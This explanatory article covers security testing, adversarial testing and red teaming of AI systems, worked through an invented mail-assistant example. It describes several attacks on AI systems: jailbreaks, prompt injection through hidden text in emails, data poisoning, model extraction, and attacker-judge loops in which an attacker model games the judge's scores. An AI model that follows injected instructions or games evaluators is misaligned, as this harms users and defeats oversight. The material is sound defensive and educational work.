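# Security testing, adversarial testing and red teaming of AI systems before release

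## What is tested before an AI system is released

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff, or outsiders who work with them, may deliberately attack the system to find out how it fails, while the company can still repair, restrict or withhold it. People call this work security testing, adversarial testing or red teaming. These names cover activities with different aims, although laws, companies and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. A result from one activity may be no evidence about another. For example, a tester who tries and fails to steal a company's model learns nothing about how readily that model explains how to make a poison.

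### Model, system and infrastructure

A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs using its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted. Few people use a model on its own. Developers build it into a system by adding standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, tools such as web search, data stores and an interface. The system runs on infrastructure, meaning servers, networks and accounts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It describes models as the core components and a system as one or more models integrated with data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces.

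The distinction between a model and the system built around it matters because the same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. If a model writes "delete the old invoices" in a chat window, someone just reads it, but if the system passes that output to a program that manages files, the program deletes the invoices. Filters reduce the danger by blocking text that the model on its own would have delivered.

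A test finding applies to the version the testers used. Ahmad and colleagues list four kinds of access for outside testers, from early snapshots without safeguards to the finished product after release. Testing an early snapshot shows the developer what the model can do while there is time to act on it, but the snapshot's safety profile differs from that of the product people will use. Testing the released product avoids this difference, but it happens after users already have access.

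### Safeguards and attacks on them

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Developers build some safeguards into the model's weights, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the system around the model, such as input and output filters and staff who monitor accounts for signs of abuse.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. It does not require programming. Outside testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures with descriptions of permitted things that look like the forbidden ones. Ahmad and colleagues call these descriptions visual synonyms. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system.

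Unlike a jailbreak, where the attacker is usually the user, prompt injection comes from a third party, who places instructions in content the model will read to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a job applicant might add white text on a white page telling any AI program that screens the application to rank it first. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions, its user's request and the applicant's document as one sequence of text, and nothing in the network reliably separates instructions from the content it is meant to process.

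The threat model determines whether such an attack is worth testing. It describes who might attack, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what must be protected. A bored student with a free account calls for different tests than an intelligence service that can bribe an engineer. Ahmad and colleagues use "threat model" more broadly, for the process of identifying and ranking risks, including those no attacker causes.

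Finally, a capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. For example, scientists who helped OpenAI assess its o1 models examined how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments. A strong result would show the developer how much depends on the safeguards, but it would not mean that an ordinary user could get such help from the product.

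### Protecting the system and protecting people

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes AI security, the defence of systems against malicious actors, from AI safety, the reduction of harm from misuse or malfunction. Security practitioners usually divide security into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or behaviour without permission) and availability (the service keeps running). Safety covers many harms that involve no attacker. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of the speech functions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found instances in which it unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

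Many faults are problems of both security and safety. CSET gives the example of a hacker who extracts private data that a model can access through a third-party plugin, which breaches confidentiality and harms the people the data describe. Theft of a model is a security failure, but it also creates a safety problem for the public because the thief can run the model without the developer's controls. If an organisation assigns security and safety to separate departments, each may assume the other is responsible for the plugin.

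*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) notes that "adversarial" sometimes refers only to malicious acts, such as gaining unauthorised access, and sometimes to any trial under extreme or unexpected conditions, including trials for bias or factual error. This makes it harder to distinguish adversarial testing from other testing. In an interview for the paper, one practitioner said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

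### Forms of release

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they differ in what a developer can still do about a fault that the testers missed.

A company may restrict a system to its own employees. This limits who can misuse it, though an outsider may still steal it and the system may still damage the company's own machines. The company may extend access to vetted partners, whom it can identify and bind by contract. With public access, anybody can open an account, but the weights stay on the company's servers. All requests pass through those servers, so the company can quickly add a filter, suspend an abusive user or switch the service off.

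When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy and can run it on private hardware. The copy does not include the developer's filters and account monitoring, though the new owner may install something similar. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a moderately skilled owner can often undo it with further training. The developer can delete the original file or publish a better version, but this does not change the copies people already have. Testing only the published version of such a model makes little sense, because some users will modify it.

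### Where the words came from

Red teams come from war games, in which part of one's own side plays the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and says red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy of the Cold War. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour back to the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel of 1812, a tabletop game with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. Both accounts may be right, because the colour is older than the American phrase. In a 1960s Pentagon game about Vietnam, red simply meant the other side, which at times included separate teams for China, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong.

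Organizations began inviting attacks on their computers soon after strangers could share a machine. Time-sharing computers of the 1960s held several users' programs and data in memory at once, and the US military worried about who could read which data. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes early "penetration studies" for the government, in which staff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to get round the controls of such machines. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson told the US Air Force that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to get past these controls. The panel thought patching the holes one by one was probably futile, and proposed concentrating the security functions in a small core of the operating system. An earlier task force had noted that operating systems were too large to test under every possible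 condition.

The modern descendant of those studies is the penetration test, in which authorised testers try to exploit weaknesses in an agreed set of targets. Red teaming also entered security work, and Majumdar and colleagues date the National Security Agency's red teams for classified systems to the 1980s. In this field, the term came to suggest a wider examination than a penetration test, covering an organisation's people and procedures as well as its machines.

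The term "adversarial" has a different origin in AI. In the early 2010s, machine learning researchers found that they could make an image classifier name the wrong object, often with high confidence, by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Much of the research that followed measured how far a classifier's accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed to change the picture more. Researchers were attacking a single, well-defined behaviour and didn't have to break into anything.

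These traditions merged once chatbots became popular. In August 2023, three organisations, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, held a public contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers' announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), gives the number of participants as 2,244, which works out to about 74 messages each. They tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One participant tricked a chatbot into revealing a fake credit card number that it was supposed to keep secret, as Michigan Public reported in *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). Other tasks among the twenty involved false claims and racial stereotypes, and participants could also score by getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematical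 problem.

Extracting a secret is clearly a test of confidentiality, whereas bad arithmetic is a defect that a user may encounter without any hostile intent. The White House welcomed this breadth. Writing as one of its science officials, Mislove (2023) said in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the event had shown the value of outside red teaming for bias, discrimination and privacy as well as for safety and security. But a security professional told Singh and colleagues that his community gets "really salty" when people who study fairness or ethics use the term "red teaming", and CSET noted that experts found prompt hacking closer to stress testing than to a traditional cyber red team. The complaint has some force, since a contest of this kind does not examine the servers, the weights or the staff, but it does not invalidate the findings about stereotypes.

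This broad use of the term soon became official. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. According to the definition, dedicated red teams most often do this testing, using adversarial methods. Its examples of flaws were harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, "limitations" and the risks of misuse.

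The words "often" and "most often" make parts of that definition optional. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that the definition extends beyond security and does not strictly require adversarial attacks. It covers an engineer who tries to copy the weights, a script that sends ten thousand hostile prompts and counts the failures, a team that spends a month trying to reach one secret by any route, and a linguist who compares what a model writes about different ethnic groups. A company that had done only one of these could truthfully report that it had red-teamed its system. CSET warned regulators that a testing requirement without an agreed definition is wide open to interpretation.

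The same order distinguished capabilities from safeguards more carefully in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" than in its definition of red-teaming, which grouped tests of both together. A model counted as a dual-use foundation model if, among other conditions, it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. The label applied even if the model had safeguards meant to prevent users from using those abilities.

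President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but some of its wording is still in use. The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST, includes the first sentence of the definition under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, and Majumdar and colleagues use nearly the same words as their working definition.

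### An invented mail assistant

Suppose a company wants to sell an email assistant. A user connects a mailbox and types a request such as "find out which plumbers are open on Sunday and write to my tenant". The assistant reads the user's email, searches the web and sends messages in the user's name.

The assistant uses a language model, whose weights the company keeps on rented servers. It also has a system prompt and three tools, for reading mail, searching and sending. One filter checks incoming text and another checks outgoing messages. A database holds past conversations and the access keys to every customer's mailbox. The safeguards are the model's refusal training, the two filters, account monitoring and a screen where the user must confirm any message to a new address. The company plans to try the assistant with its own staff, then with twenty partner firms, and then open it to the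 public. It will not publish the weights.

The customers are private individuals and small businesses, such as a landlord and a dental practice, but other people could also be harmed. The dentist's patients never agreed to let an AI system read their letters. Anyone who knows the practice's address, or who publishes a web page that the search tool may find, can give the model text to read.

Some harms can come from attackers. A stranger's email might contain hidden instructions to forward the patients' letters. A thief might steal the access keys from the database and read every mailbox without using the model, or copy the model's weights. A flood of requests might take the service down. A paying customer might use the assistant to send a fraudulent offer to hundreds of pensioners. Other harms are accidental, such as when the assistant sends a patient's test results to a different patient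 with the same name.

For work on a product like this, the three names have the following working definitions:

- Security testing means checking whether an attacker can compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, its data, its model weights or its infrastructure.
- Adversarial testing means applying hostile inputs to a specified behaviour and measuring how often, or under what pressure, it fails.
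- A red-team exercise is a bounded engagement in which a team pursues an adversary's goal and chooses its own route.

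## Security testing: can an attacker compromise the system?

Testers need to agree on what counts as a compromise before they attack the mail assistant. Reading the patients' letters or copying the weights would breach confidentiality. Rewriting the system prompt or sending a message in the dentist's name would breach integrity, and flooding the system with requests so that customers are shut out would breach availability. A tester can attempt each of these and show whether it worked, which is harder with a goal such as "the assistant should be trustworthy".

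The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, uses a longer list. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) adds authenticity (proof that information comes from a trusted source), authorization, and the ability to receive updates securely and promptly. The agency includes updates because it believes no device can be completely secure. Manufacturers will learn of flaws after selling a device, and they can't fix those flaws if the device can't be updated.

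### From the inventory to the retest

The usual procedure for security testing predates chatbots. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya et al., 2008), which NIST publishes as SP 800-115, defines testing as exercising a system under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. It distinguishes testing from examination, in which assessors read documents, settings and logs, and from interviews with staff. A thorough assessment combines all three methods, and people often call the whole assessment security testing.

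Testers start by listing the system's assets and entry points. The mail assistant's assets include the mailbox keys, the stored conversations and the model weights. Its entry points are the places where an outsider's data or commands can get in: the login page, incoming mail, the web pages that the search tool fetches, the screens that support staff use, and the channel through which suppliers deliver updates. The last two are easy to overlook because customers never see them.

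The threat model then pairs assets with attackers and records the testers' assumptions, which help determine which attacks they test. The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data passing through it. A manufacturer who assumed the network was safe would leave every attack that starts there out of the test plan, and readers of the report could detect the omission only from the stated assumptions.

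Next, testers read code and configuration. Scarfone and colleagues consider such examination more likely than testing to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. When attacking a system, testers have limited time and avoid techniques that might disrupt the service. A firewall's rules, for example, show every path it leaves open, including any that testers did not try when attacking from outside.

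Scanning takes the least effort of any step. A port scanner lists the machines that answer and the services they offer. A vulnerability scanner compares software versions and responses with the signatures of known flaws. It can cover a large network quickly, but it often reports flaws that don't exist and misses any flaw it has no signature for. It also rates each weakness separately, so it will label two weaknesses as low severity even if an attacker could combine them to take control of a machine.

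Penetration testing addresses that problem, because testers try to exploit what they find and then use the result to go further. Scarfone and colleagues describe four phases (planning, discovery, attack and reporting), with a loop from attack back to discovery. Suppose a tester gets into a support account for the mail assistant. The account doesn't give access to any mailbox, but it shows the names of internal machines, so the tester returns to discovery with those names. Testers who will attack from both outside and inside the network usually start outside, so that they don't use knowledge an outsider would lack. In some tests, they also hide from the organisation's technical staff to see whether anyone notices, which is closer to a red-team exercise.

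NIST includes penetration testing as control CA-8 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control's wording, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, leaves blanks for how often the organisation tests and which systems it tests. An organisation that writes "every three years" and "the public website" satisfies the wording, so a claim to follow CA-8 means little to a customer who has not seen how the company filled in the blanks. An optional addition to the control requires independent testers, which STIG Viewer's *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team* describes as people with no actual or perceived conflict of interest in the development, operation or management of the system.

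### Severity, repair and retesting

A severity rating combines how hard a flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attacker could do by exploiting it. The most common scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as whether the attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account, and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST publishes these scores in its public database of known vulnerabilities.

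A general score does not reflect the product in which the flaw occurs. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a file server that a scanner rates as a moderate risk because it transmits passwords without encryption. If the organisation uses the server only for anonymous public downloads, there are no passwords to steal and the real risk may be much lower. They advise assessors to set the risk level themselves.

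FDA asks medical device manufacturers to judge security risks by exploitability rather than by a probability calculated from past incidents, because an attacker who finds a software fault can trigger it continuously. A clinician may run into the same fault only once in a while, so the manufacturer may reasonably accept it if it is otherwise harmless. FDA adds that if a penetration tester could exploit a flaw, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

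After a flaw is repaired, the tester repeats the original attack, tries close variants, and checks that the repair has not damaged something else. NIST's control SA-11 assigns much of this work to the developer. Under the control, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *SA-11 Developer Testing and Evaluation*, the developer must plan assessments, test at a chosen depth and coverage, produce evidence of the results, correct the flaws and have a "verifiable flaw remediation process". Verification matters because a closed ticket shows only that somebody believed the problem was solved. A repair also changes the system, and NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SA-11*, warns that changes such as upgrading or replacing a component may weaken controls that worked before.

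A good repair also addresses the cause of the flaw. If testers find a server without a security update, an administrator can install the update in minutes, but testers will find another such server next time if nobody is responsible for updates. Scarfone and colleagues list poor update management, missing security requirements and inadequate training among the common root causes.

### What AI adds to the targets

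An AI system has all the targets of an ordinary online service and several more. The most valuable may be the weights, which the developer usually keeps in one or a few large files. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A company can't disable stolen weights the way it can reset a stolen password. Testers therefore check which people and programs can read the files, and whether anyone would notice such a large transfer out of the company.

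Model files can also be a security risk, because some formats allow them to contain code that runs when a computer loads the file. A company that downloads a model from a public site should treat it with the same suspicion as any other program from an unknown source.

Outsiders can get text into the system through its training data or its retrieval store. Training data shapes the model's weights before release. A retrieval store holds documents that the system looks up and adds to the model's input while it answers. Testers check who can write to each. For a retrieval store, they also check who can read each document, because copying a document into the store may remove the access restrictions it had in its original folder.

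The inference interface receives requests for the running model. The usual tests of logins and request limits apply, but testers should also examine the model's answers, which carry information about the model and its training data. Tool permissions determine what harm a misled model can do. Tenant separation keeps apart customers ("tenants") who share servers, and it can fail in any component that handles more than one tenant's data.

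NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), provides a common vocabulary for attacks. Its subjects include data poisoning, privacy breaches, abuse, and evasion attacks such as adversarial examples. It classifies attacks by learning method, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowing the stage is especially useful to a tester because testing the login page may not reveal an attack that took place during training.

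- Poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants, sometimes only when a particular word or pattern appears.
- Extraction covers two attacks. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model or recover details of it. In training-data extraction, he gets the model to output text that it memorised during training.
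- Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the record itself stays hidden. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns the diagnosis.

Which of these attacks matter depends on how the company built the product. If it never trains the mail assistant's model on customers' mail, nobody can infer from the weights whether a patient's letter was in the training data. If it later trains on that mail to improve the replies, membership inference and training-data extraction both become part of the threat model, even though the user interface hasn't changed.

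Testers also use ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from gathering information to causing damage, and includes case studies. Teams can use it to find attacks missing from their threat model, but it can only list attacks that someone has already seen or thought of.

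### Three findings in the mail assistant

Suppose a security tester examines the assistant while only the company's staff are using it.

She finds an over-broad permission by reading the configuration. When a customer connects a mailbox, the assistant requests a key from the mail provider that gives full control of the account, although it needs only to read and send. She uses the key for a test mailbox directly with the mail provider. She deletes a message, creates a rule that forwards all incoming mail, and writes to a new address without the confirmation screen, which only the assistant enforces. Her evidence is the permission setting, a log of the three actions and the state of the mailbox afterwards.

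The tester rates the severity as high, although one could defend medium because an attacker would first have to obtain a key. With this permission, someone who steals the keys from the database can control every mailbox, and a forwarding rule continues to work after the company has replaced the stolen keys. The developers limit the assistant's own key to read-only access. They put a separate sending key in a small program that checks for the customer's confirmation whenever the address is new, and they cancel the old keys, which would otherwise keep their full permissions. In the retest, the tester repeats the three actions with an old key and with a new read-only key. The provider must refuse all of them, and ordinary searches and replies must still work.

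To look for leaks between customers, she opens two accounts with invented mail. In the first, she places a letter from a clinic containing a made-up phrase and asks the assistant what the clinic wrote last week. When she asks the same question from the second account, the answer contains the phrase in all ten attempts. According to the code, this happens because the assistant stores recent answers for an hour to save computing time and looks them up by the wording of the question, without checking who asked.

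She rates this flaw critical because triggering it takes no skill or bad intent. Two dental practices could read each other's letters by asking the same ordinary question. The developers change the program so that it looks up stored answers by customer as well as by question, and takes the customer's identity from the login. They delete the existing stored answers and search the logs for employees who may have received a colleague's mail. To retest the system, the tester repeats the original pair of questions, then uses both accounts at the same time and looks for the made-up phrase in other places that customers share, such as the conversation history and the store of attachments. The developers add her test to the automatic checks they run on each new version.

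For the third finding, a scanner flags an outdated library (a ready-made software component) that opens email attachments. The library's version number matches an entry in a public database of flaws. The match is weak evidence by itself, because some suppliers repair a flaw without changing the version number. The tester therefore checks whether the assistant uses the affected function, and finds that it does so for every attachment, including those from strangers. The tester then opens a harmless test file in an isolated copy of the system, and the library crashes.

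The public database rates the flaw critical because in many products it lets attackers run their own programs. In the mail assistant, the library runs in an isolated process with no access to the network or the keys, so the company lowers the rating to high. A reviewer who doubted the isolation could reasonably keep the original rating. For medical devices, the FDA is stricter about flaws in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and tells manufacturers to design them out. The developers install the current version of the library. In the retest, the tester scans the program on the running servers as well as its source code, because the servers may still contain an old copy of the library. She then opens the test file again, along with a selection of normal attachments.

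### Why some weaknesses stay open

The three repairs work because the developers could find the cause in a setting, a line of code or a version number. Once the program checks the customer's identity before returning a stored answer, the tester can draw conclusions about customers she never tested, because the same check applies to all of them. Conventional software also has erratic faults. Some appear only when two operations happen within a fraction of a second of each other, and they can take weeks to reproduce, but a programmer can still find and remove the cause.

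Suppose the tester also finds that hidden text in an email makes the model forward a patient's letter in one attempt out of a hundred. Specialists disagree about whether to class such prompt injection as a security flaw. The weakness results from billions of weights that also produce the model's useful behaviour, rather than from any line of code. The developers can train the model further on such emails, which will probably lower the rate. But even if the training had no effect, a retest of twenty attempts would have an 82% chance of finding no failure (0.99^20). A longer retest would give a better estimate for the same hidden text, but an attacker can use different wording, another language or an attachment. The extra training may also weaken a refusal that worked before.

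Engineers can often limit the consequences of a weakness they cannot remove. If the program that holds the sending key refuses to send to any address the customer has not confirmed, the model cannot forward the letter to a stranger, whatever instructions the hidden text contains. The tester can verify this restriction the same way as any other access rule. However, the hidden text could still cause the model to send the letter to an address the customer confirmed last month, or to give the customer a false summary of it. A developer can measure and reduce the rate of these failures but has no basis for marking the finding closed.

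### What a regulator asks to see

A company can question its own testers, but a regulator usually has to judge a test from documents. Medical device regulation provides an example of what those documents may contain, and FDA's security objectives also apply to devices that include AI.

The legal duties come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, are able to connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly and includes a device with a USB port, even if the manufacturer never meant anyone to put it online. When the manufacturer of a cyber device applies to sell it, the statute requires:

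- a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device is on the market, with procedures for disclosing them;
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, including regular updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components.

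These duties don't explicitly include penetration testing. FDA recommends the tests in its guidance, but a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance recommends evidence that each security requirement is met and that each protection stops the threat it addresses. It also recommends vulnerability testing, which includes feeding the device malformed inputs, combining weaknesses and searching the code for built-in passwords. For a penetration test, FDA recommends reporting the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. If an outside firm did the work, FDA recommends submitting the firm's original report, which makes it harder to omit an awkward finding than if the manufacturer submitted only a summary.

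The manufacturer should also explain any decision not to fix a finding or to fix it later. If it postpones a fix, FDA asks for the expected date, whether devices sold in the meantime will receive the update, and how long the update will take to reach them.

The recommendations are not binding, but they can affect whether a manufacturer may sell its product. FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The agency may ask for more performance data, and if the data is inadequate, it would likely find that the product is not equivalent to the one already on the market. The manufacturer could not then sell it on the basis of equivalence. A manufacturer that submits no test results therefore needs other convincing evidence.

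### A report with no findings

When penetration testers find nothing, a reader needs the items that FDA requests to judge what that result means. Two testers with an ordinary customer account for three days and six testers with the source code for two months could both truthfully report no successful attack. NIST's discussion of CA-8, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, refers to resistance to adversaries within constraints such as time, resources and skills. Real attackers may have more time, resources and skill than the testers, and they don't have to avoid methods that would crash the service.

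The tested system may also differ from the one in use. Companies often have good reasons to test a copy, such as to avoid exposing real patients' letters, but Scarfone and colleagues note that copies are seldom configured exactly like the original, so testers can miss flaws. They also report that administrators sometimes tighten settings before an announced test and restore the old ones afterwards. Even if the tested system matches the one in use, the result applies only to the system at the time of the test. A new tool, a change of supplier or a newly discovered flaw in an old library can make the result out of date within a week.

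Security testing does not cover a paying customer who uses the mail assistant to defraud pensioners, because he doesn't break into anything and the permissions, databases and libraries all work as designed.

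## Adversarial testing: how often does a behaviour fail under attack?

Testers can measure how readily the mail assistant would help such a customer by asking it for fraudulent letters in many different ways and counting how often it writes one. Researchers developed this kind of adversarial testing on image classifiers, where the permitted attack and the failure both have exact definitions. With language models, testers have to choose both definitions themselves, and a different choice can change the measured failure rate from 1% to 95%.

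### From pictures to text

An image classifier f assigns a label to a picture x. A loss function L measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label y, and a higher loss means a worse answer. The attacker looks for a change δ to the picture that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. In one common version, colour values range from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change each by at most 8, which people hardly notice. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, calculates how small changes to the values would affect the loss, takes a small step in the direction that raises it, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Researchers then report the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Since a better attack might have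 found changes that this one missed, that share is an upper bound on the classifier's robustness.

Text has no natural ε. A customer can put the same request into Welsh, a film script or a string of innocent questions, so a limit on the number of altered letters would exclude most of the attacks people really use. Text also consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, which makes gradient attacks on language models unreliable. These attacks also take a lot of computation. GCG, a well-known one, runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a suffix of only 20 tokens.

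There is also no correct label y. If a customer asks for a letter to pensioners about an investment, no answer key lists the acceptable replies, so a person has to judge whether the assistant's letter would help someone commit fraud.

These differences affect whether people or algorithms are better at finding attacks. In ordinary computer security, people find most new attacks with help from software. Image classifiers were an exception, because algorithms that needed little computation broke them far more effectively than any person could. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers expected the same of language models, but human experts working by trial and error still routinely beat automated attacks.

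### Specifying the behaviour and the attacks

"The assistant should not support fraud" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that when a customer asks for a message meant to trick the recipient into paying for something worthless, the assistant does not write one that the customer could send. Under this wording, an assistant that first refuses but then supplies the message has failed.

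The testers also need a companion test with legitimate requests, such as a licensed pension adviser's invitation to a seminar, because a program that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) applies this point to suicide and self-harm. According to a summary in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a model that refuses every question on the subject may score well on a test of refusals, even though a person with suicidal thoughts may need an empathetic answer and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance.

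Next, the testers choose the attack population, the range of attacks they want to draw a conclusion about. They can derive it from the threat model. An amateur fraudster copies jailbreaks from a forum, while a professional group might write its own software and try thousands of variations overnight. The threat model also specifies what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see its answers and its internal scores for them, and those who see only the answers. The mail assistant's customers belong to the last group, because the company does not publish the weights.

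Suppose the testers write 50 fraudulent requests, covering schemes such as false invoices and worthless bonds, and disguise each in 20 ways, for example as a scene from a novel or a training exercise for bank staff. They run all 1,000 attempts against the complete system, including its filters, and 30 produce a letter the customer could send.

If the testers count attempts, the attack success rate is 3%. If the 30 successes involve 15 of the 50 requests, the rate per request is 30%. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to look good will prefer the smaller one. The 30% figure better reflects the risk from a fraudster, who needs only one disguise to work to get the letter he wants. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, define the rate by attempts and warn against using it to compare different applications,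 since attempts that suit a banking chatbot may be irrelevant elsewhere.

Both figures should be reported with their uncertainty. For 30 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to a little over 4%. The real interval is wider here because 20 disguised versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 20 unrelated attempts.

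### Attacker, target and judge

Writing 1,000 attempts by hand is slow, so testers often leave most of the work to language models. An attacker model receives a description of the goal and writes an attempt. The target, the system under test, answers it. A judge model reads the request and the answer and scores how far the answer achieves the goal.

In a simple arrangement, the process stops there and the judge's scores go into the report. In a stronger one, the scores go back to the attacker model. For example, the attacker model prompts the mail assistant to write a letter offering a bond that does not exist. The assistant refuses, and the judge scores the response 1 out of 10. The attacker model then presents the letter as teaching material for bank staff. The assistant produces an outline without names or figures, which the judge scores 4. The next prompt is to complete the outline. The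 loop continues until a response scores high enough or the testers' budget runs out.

Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks as versions of this loop and run it in several ways. Their reinforcement-learning attack uses the scores as rewards to adjust the attacker model's weights, so that it gets better at attacking this particular target. Their search attack keeps a pool of attempts, and a language model rewrites the most promising ones to form the next generation. A gradient attack uses the target's internal calculations instead of a judge's assessment. Human attackers go through the same loop mentally.

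An attacker model in such a loop learns to raise the judge's score, which can rise without the target producing a harmful answer. If the judge gives high scores to long, confident text, the attacker model will eventually find inputs that make the target write long, confident nonsense. Judges are neural networks, as susceptible to adversarial inputs as the models they grade. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

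### When the judge is wrong

Judges also make mistakes when nobody is exploiting them. They may overlook harmful details, or favour longer answers or models from their own maker, according to Business Standard's account of the Anthropic paper. They may also pass an answer because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions directly follow.

When failures are rare, even a small error rate in the judge can greatly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose the assistant fails in 5 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge catches all five but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers. The judge will flag about 20 harmless answers along with the 5 harmful ones. The testers would report a failure rate of about 2.5% instead of 0.5%, and about four out of five of their findings would be false.

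If the testers know how often the judge errs, they can correct for it. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches, and e the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share s·p + e·(1 − p) of all answers, so

p = (flagged share − e) / (s − e)

With s = 100%, e = 2% and a flagged share of 2.5%, the formula gives a true rate of about 0.5%. But if e is actually 2.4%, the true rate is only 0.1%. People would have to label thousands of answers to estimate e that precisely, so when failures are rare, testers do better to read all 25 flagged answers themselves. They should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, to look for failures it missed.

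In guidance on designing evaluations, Anthropic recommends calibrating judges against labels from human experts and publishing the agreement. It also suggests considering a judge from a different model than the one under test. The choice of reference matters a great deal. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse after release. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations which that classifier missed would not lower it.

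### Repeated attempts and clean results

A low attack success rate per attempt may offer little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, this is about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
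|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The table also shows why account monitoring is useful. If the mail assistant's company suspends an account after 20 suspicious requests, a customer whose attempts each succeed with probability 0.1% has about a 2% chance of getting his letter before the suspension. He can open more accounts, but each one takes time and may require a credit card. Someone who downloads a model's weights has no account to suspend, so his attempts aren't limited in this way.

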